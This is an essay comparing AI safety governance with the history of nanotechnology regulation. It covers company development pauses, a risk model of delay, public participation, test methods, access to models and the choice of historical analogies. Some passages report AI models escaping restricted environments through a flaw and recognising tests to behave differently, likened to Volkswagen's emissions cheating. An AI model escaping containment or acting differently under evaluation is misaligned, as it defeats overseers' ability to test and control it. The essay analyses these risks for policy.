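OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks. The company used it to repair its defences and had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which uncovered previously unknown flaws. That was useful engineering, but the laboratory work in the biology trial alone took eight weeks, longer than any of these pauses except possibly Anthropic's. Six weeks might be enough to commission harder test tasks if a company hired many people at once, but it is too short to design, run and analyse a large trial.

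The argument for a longer delay is that researchers need time to study existing models before new ones arrive. Gan's model divides the danger of losing control of AI into a risk for every month a company operates a capable model and a risk for every step towards a stronger one. Delay lets researchers learn more about safety before the next step, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use, so it helps only if they learn enough to outweigh the added risk.

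Gan takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if AI development continues at full speed. He assumes that a 12-month pause near the start would reduce it to 40 per cent. Both numbers are judgements built into the model, so they are not evidence that a pause would work.

His more useful result comes from comparing sources of computing for safety research. If the company diverts computing from customers and uses most of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. Letting the company slow capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, the same diversion from customers reduces it to 14 per cent. In these cases customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

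The answer changes for a company that already devotes most of its computing to research. In Gan's model, slowing capability research becomes the cheaper choice once that research takes more than 64 per cent of the company's computing. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing costs go to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that may be free use or safety work, but on Gan's reading, Anthropic should slow its capability research.

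Competition is the most common objection. A company that stops alone loses customers and may do little to reduce the risk if a less careful rival takes its place. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The objection deserves some caution because these companies profit from continuing. The problem is still real, but it is a better argument for a rule that applies to every company than for carrying on.

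Delay also postpones benefits, such as the new medicines and stronger defences for critical infrastructure that Lehane mentions, and it harms people who would have received a treatment sooner. A moratorium on nanomaterials could have lasted decades. A delay for AI could be much shorter, because many of the open questions would take months to study, but only if somebody decided beforehand which studies it was for and what results would end it.

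Enforcement is the weakest part of the current proposals. Altman and Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each capability threshold, but InfoCom reports that their plan leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Gan, however, cites research suggesting that authorities could use chips to monitor large training runs, and that cloud companies can distinguish training a model from running it for customers. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, so inspectors could enforce a cap on large training runs more easily than a promise to use the time for safety.

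## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Andrew Maynard has helped to write two accounts of nanotechnology's history that offer different lessons for AI. In one, nanotechnology succeeded because its supporters brought many groups into the discussion early, which the AI industry has failed to do. In the other, researchers produced safety data too late, and often in a form that regulators could not use.

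### A success or a missed warning?

Maynard and Dudley gave the favourable account in a 2023 article for The Conversation, where academics write for the general public. They recall that nanotechnology in the early 2000s faced campaigns by groups such as Friends of the Earth, fears about jobs, and bombings by environmental extremists who targeted researchers. Its supporters had watched the public turn against genetically modified crops and worried that nanotechnology would be next. The NNI therefore brought together officials, scientists, developers, teachers and activists, and the 2003 nanotechnology act wrote broad participation into law. Maynard and Dudley argue that this work, along with agreed standards and projects at the OECD, laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive.

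Maynard and Dudley call AI development "much more exclusionary" than nanotechnology development. In 2023 the White House prioritized meetings with the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings relied mainly on technical experts. Maynard and Dudley argue that people outside the field can often understand what a technology will mean for society even if they cannot explain how it works.

Maynard is partly judging his own work here, and he was less satisfied at the time. In 2008 he and three colleagues, led by Steffen Foss Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark, compared nanotechnology with 12 lessons the European Environment Agency drew from earlier failures, such as those involving PCBs and ozone-depleting chemicals. Nanowerk (2008) quotes their conclusion that people were "doing some things right" but might still repeat old and costly mistakes. In *Nanotechnology: Learning From Past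 Mistakes* (2008), a statement from the Wilson Center's nanotechnology project, Hansen complains that "stakeholders and the public are not being fully engaged". Companies were already advertising about 800 nanotechnology products by then. The participation Maynard later praised was therefore still incomplete in 2008, by his own group's account, when it would have counted as early.

Five years later, the group expanded the paper into a chapter for the agency, *Nanotechnology — early lessons from early warnings* (Hansen, Maynard and colleagues, 2013). It describes the world's response to the warning signs as "patchy at best", though better than the response to earlier technologies. Governments had been slow to collect even basic facts about production, use and whether protective equipment worked. It also warns that researchers can miss a danger by asking the wrong questions, as when doctors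 studying radiation and asbestos concentrated on immediate effects.

Hansen and Gee (2014), in *Adequate and anticipatory research on the potential hazards of emerging technologies*, report that the European Union set aside €3.5 billion from 2007 for nanotechnology, new materials and production methods. By 2011 it had given €82 million, or 2.3 per cent, to projects on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. The true share was probably higher, because the €3.5 billion covers seven years and subjects other than nanotechnology. Across several programmes, the share for safety research was about 4 per cent in biotechnology and 0.09 per cent in information technology, where the research was on electromagnetic fields. Hansen and Gee recommend 5 to 15 per cent. They blame the low shares on scattered funding decisions, optimism about new technology, and a habit of treating a lack of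 evidence of harm as evidence that there is none.

Both accounts can be true because they concern different outcomes. Participation can produce trust and agreed standards without producing any toxicity results. The OECD's work fits both accounts, since governments agreed to cooperate but took more than 15 years to agree on a method for measuring particle size. The accounts conflict only if "success" means that early participation protected people's health.

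### Did early participation prevent harm?

No nanomaterial is known to have caused a disaster. Participation could explain this, but so could modest hazards or the small number of people exposed to the dangerous materials.

Suppose 10,000 workers handle a material without protection. If it causes serious disease in one worker in 100,000, there will probably be no cases, and even perfect precautions will prevent almost nothing. If it harms one in 100, precautions that halve the risk will prevent 50 cases. To credit participation with preventing those 50 cases, a researcher would need to know how dangerous the material was, how many people handled it, and which precautions employers took because outsiders had asked for them. Data on the first two arrived late or not at all, as the critical account describes. Without those data, the favourable account cannot show that participation prevented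 harm.

Better evidence would be a specific decision that unions, campaigners or members of the public had changed. Researchers could compare exposure at the affected factories with exposure at similar factories that used the same material but made no such change, and would have to follow both groups of workers for decades. If neither group fell ill despite high exposure at the unchanged factories, modest hazards would be the better explanation. If few people at either set of factories had handled the material, slow uptake would be the better explanation. Maynard and Dudley's article makes no such comparison.

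Participation may have had more effect on public opinion. Bosso reviewed nearly 90 academic papers on governing nanotechnology and found that the early ones repeatedly invoked the backlash against genetically modified crops. They usually recommended educating people so that they would accept the new technology. No comparable backlash against nanotechnology followed, so by that standard the effort worked.

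Public participation may also have been unnecessary. Sutcliffe's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* reports that public consultations found people generally supportive of new technologies if they were useful and did not cause more problems than they solved. The EU's requirement to label nanoscale ingredients in cosmetics apparently had no effect on sales. A consultation for the German government found most of the aversion among experts and academics. Bosso notes that even the alarming AOL News series of 2010 attracted little public attention. The consultations were a form of participation, so they cannot show what people would have thought without any, but these reports give little sign that the public was close to revolt.

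Participation can also focus on the wrong subject. Sutcliffe quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who regretted worrying about nanotechnology as a whole (the "ology") instead of working out which materials were dangerous, and thought "we probably lost ten years because of this". Being smaller than 100 nanometres is a poor guide to a material's risk, so a debate about everything below that size mixes sunscreen with nanotubes. "AI" is at least as broad a label as "nanotechnology", so a public meeting about AI in general may achieve less than one about a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants.

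### Who would take part in decisions about AI?

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, looked for lessons from earlier technologies that AI policy had ignored. They examined 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and drew six lessons from research on other technologies. Within a country, governments should share decisions with civil society as well as companies, do more than correct markets, and aim at social problems as well as growth. The other three lessons are to cooperate internationally, learn from computing ethics, and adopt an approach called Responsible Innovation.

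Responsible Innovation is an approach in which researchers are meant to anticipate a technology's effects, involve the people affected, reflect on their own assumptions, and change course in response. European projects have applied it to nanotechnology, for instance by having social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. But most of this work happened within individual projects, where it could influence an experiment more easily than a country's policy or a company's sales.

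AI ethics has mostly copied its principles from medical ethics, which assumes that the research itself is worth doing and that the main task is to protect the patient. Ulnicane and colleagues point out that nobody can assume every AI product is worth building. People who start from that assumption discuss how to build a system fairly and may never ask whether to build it.

Ulnicane and colleagues also warn that companies can capture a public forum because they are better organised and have more money than other participants. This weakens the advice to involve more people. If 50 groups attend a meeting but only five can pay staff to prepare, those five may still determine the result. Ulnicane and colleagues want the state to balance the competing interests, but a state that depends on the companies for advice may not do so.

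AI policy has changed since Maynard and Dudley wrote, but some of their criticism still applies. California and the EU now require certain disclosures, and outside evaluators work inside leading companies. These evaluators are somewhat independent of the developers, but they are AI specialists, and Maynard and Dudley were asking for people with other kinds of knowledge.

Researchers on both nanomaterials and AI have paid little attention to how people use the products. Teachers, nurses and office workers know things about their own use of AI that a developer would struggle to learn in a laboratory. They could help most by choosing what to study, though someone would still have to do the measurements.

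### Products that change faster than the evidence

AI companies replace their models within months, so a result about a model goes out of date much sooner than a result about a nanotube. A forecast based on nanotechnology would therefore overestimate how long evidence about AI will remain useful.

Nanomaterials also come in many versions, which makes this contrast with AI smaller than it looks. Hansen, Maynard and colleagues cite a claim that single-walled carbon nanotubes alone have up to 50,000 potential combinations of structure, length, coating and production method. Choi and colleagues' thorough testing programme implies a price of about $4.5 million for each, so testing them all would cost about $225 billion. Most will never be sold, but with so many possible versions, toxicologists could not rely on testing one material at a time. They needed rules for applying a result from one nanotube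 to another. AI researchers need similar rules for applying results from one model to its successor, and they have less time to find them.

One advantage of replacing AI models rapidly is that a company may correct a fault in the next version, provided somebody has found it by then. A nanomaterial maker might have to rebuild a production line to correct a fault.

Nanotechnology also spread more slowly than its promoters expected. Science 2.0 reported a Lux Research forecast that products containing it would make up about 15 per cent of global output by 2014. Slower growth meant fewer people were exposed while researchers did their experiments. In contrast, AI companies can offer a new model to all their customers in a day, because they only have to copy software and provide the computers to run it.

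If the number of users doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a study that lasts t months. A product whose users double every year has four times as many users at the end of a two-year study as at the start. If they double every four months, it has 64 times as many. Researchers who rely on the nanotechnology precedent will therefore underestimate how many people a late result could affect.

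Some nanomaterials did spread quickly. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology at university, cites quantum dots in television screens and the lipid nanoparticles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Companies rarely sold either as "nanotechnology". The vaccines reached huge numbers of people within about a year, but only after clinical trials, and rapid uptake is less alarming when the law requires strong evidence before the first sale.

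The essay also contrasts how the two fields are funded. The American government spent roughly $45 billion on the NNI over 25 years and could wait for results. AI relies mostly on private investors, who the writer estimates have put in at least ten times as much. The comparison is rough and comes from an opinion piece, but investors who expect a return do have a reason to oppose a long delay.

### Tests that need a cooperative subject

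Toxicologists had early findings to build on. In 1990 two teams reported that metal oxide particles 20 to 30 nanometres wide inflamed rats' lungs far more than particles 250 to 500 nanometres wide. In 1992 another experiment suggested that surface area predicted this damage better than mass. Later teams disagreed about surface area, but they were testing a clear hypothesis with familiar methods.

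Employers could also use older knowledge. A sealed enclosure contains a powder whether or not it is toxic, and Bosso argues that experience with asbestos and silica was enough to justify controlling dust before anyone knew exactly how toxic a new material was.

AI researchers have fewer existing methods to adapt than nanotoxicologists had. Software security provides ways to test whether someone can break into a program, but there is no long record of experiments on programs that might deceive their testers. Precautions are also less certain to work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a restricted environment by finding a flaw in it, which a powder cannot do. Both differences suggest that AI risk science will have more trouble than nanotoxicology did at the same stage, although most AI experiments are much quicker.

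A related difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a particle cannot do. Nanoparticles interfered with many experiments and spoiled them, but a careful laboratory could detect this with a control. Once it had found the right control for a given particle and test, that control kept working. A more capable AI model may recognise tests that its predecessor did not, so testers may have to solve the same problem repeatedly.

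Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent than nanotubes for AI models that behave differently when tested. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers intended the deception, and an AI developer may not, but in both cases evaluators need evidence from ordinary use as well as from tests. AI developers hold most of the evidence from ordinary use.

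### Access before release and control after it

University toxicologists could often buy a nanomaterial and test it without the manufacturer's help. Outsiders can usually pay to query a closed AI model, but the developer decides whether they may study its training, its internal computations or a version without safety filters. Ulnicane and colleagues quote a European advisory committee's 2017 warning that five technology companies controlled most AI development, including the data and expertise.

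Because of this concentration, a large AI developer has the staff and computers to test its own product immediately, while many nanomaterial start-ups could not afford a single long animal study. But it also gives the developer more influence over what others learn about the product. Hansen and Gee describe an older example, leaded petrol, whose makers controlled nearly all of the limited research into its dangers from the 1920s to the 1960s. Nanomaterial companies kept secrets, but they never had that much control over the science. The case for giving outsiders a legal right of access is therefore stronger for AI than it was for nanomaterials.

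An AI model that runs only on the developer's computers is easier to control after release than a nanomaterial. The company can withdraw it, restrict what it does or change it for every user within hours, but nobody can do this with particles in a river. Acting late is still a problem, because withdrawal cannot undo earlier harm and customers may have come to depend on the model. But it is a smaller problem than the history of nanomaterials suggests, so the Collingridge dilemma is less severe for such models.

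By contrast, a developer cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, because anyone may have a copy. In one respect this is worse than a chemical spill. A factory that loses a gram of nanotubes has lost only that gram, while anyone with one copy of a model can make any number of others at almost no cost. But open weights also let independent researchers examine a model closely, which solves much of the access problem.

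AI may also speed up research into its own safety, which no nanomaterial could do. But researchers would then have to judge how much to trust work done by the systems they are studying.

### Choosing an analogy to suit the conclusion

Anyone who wants a particular AI policy can find a technology whose history seems to support it. Ulnicane and colleagues found policy papers that used the internet this way. A consultancy cited it as proof that a basic technology can serve everyone, and a free-market research centre used the 1990s as a model for policies that favour growth. Neither example mentioned surveillance or the people left without access. By contrast, a study for the European Parliament claimed that AI would change society too much for the internet or mobile phones to be a useful starting point.

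*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies, but not with nanotechnology. Vermeer chose the four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had dealt with them, and partly because they differ from one another. He concludes that none fits perfectly and that which fits best depends on how AI develops.

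| Precedent | When it would suit AI | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | AI is very dangerous and expensive, and needs physical equipment that authorities can monitor | An international agency |
| The internet | AI poses little risk | Standards led by private organisations |
| Genetic engineering | AI is easy to obtain but may be very dangerous | Rules based on agreement among researchers, with help from trusted public bodies |
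| Encryption | AI is easy to obtain but may be very dangerous | Caution, because controls on copying software often fail |

The last two precedents apply to the same circumstances but lead to different lessons. In the 1970s genetic engineers observed a voluntary pause while they agreed on safety rules. The American government restricted exports of encryption products for years, but determined users abroad still obtained them. Vermeer therefore advises against relying on control over the distribution of software or model weights. He attributes the success of the genetics pause largely to a small community that agreed about the risks, and AI researchers have no such agreement.

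His scheme also shows how arguing from precedent can be circular. Someone who knew how dangerous AI would become could use the scheme to pick the right precedent, but people usually cite a precedent to persuade others how dangerous AI is. A person who compares AI with nuclear weapons rather than the internet has already assumed that the danger is great rather than small.

Collections of past mistakes have a similar bias. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume concentrated on cases in which people ignored warnings and suffered for it, so it could not show how often early warnings turn out to be wrong. The agency's second volume did examine false alarms. Nanotechnology is a useful case partly because its outcome was less clear. Some warnings, such as those about long nanotubes, proved justified, and others did not.

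The debate about nanotubes also includes a good analogy. Toxicologists turned the comparison with asbestos into a prediction about which nanotubes would be harmful, and experiments mostly supported that prediction. The analogy with genetically modified crops was much vaguer, and people could interpret almost any public reaction as confirming it or as proof that they had prevented a backlash.

Researchers can use the comparison with nanotechnology to suggest what AI companies, funders and regulators will do in similar circumstances, then check each suggestion against what happens in AI. They cannot use it to predict how dangerous an AI model is, because models and particles cause harm in different ways. The table compares the main inferences with what has happened in AI.

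| Inference from nanotechnology | Result for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can sell a product before outsiders can measure its dangers | Survives | AI developers do more testing, but they control access to closed models |
| More papers do not guarantee usable answers | Survives | Trials can be too small, and models can outgrow the tests |
| Researchers should develop test methods before they urgently need them | Survives and matters more | Good methods take years, while models change within months |
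| Governments should collect facts about use early | Survives | Tests of a model cannot show who uses it or for what |
| Early participation prevents harm | Unproven for both | Modest hazards or slow uptake could also explain nanotechnology's record |
| A sound result will guide decisions for decades | Fails | Developers soon replace the model that researchers tested |
| Slow uptake will give researchers time | Fails | Companies can release a model to all their customers at once |
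| A product will not change its behaviour because someone is testing it | Fails | Some models recognise tests |
| Nobody can take a product back after release | Fails for models on the developer's computers, survives for open weights | Developers can withdraw the first kind but cannot recall copies of the second |
| No known nanotechnology disaster means that AI will probably be safe | Fails | The two technologies cause harm in different ways |
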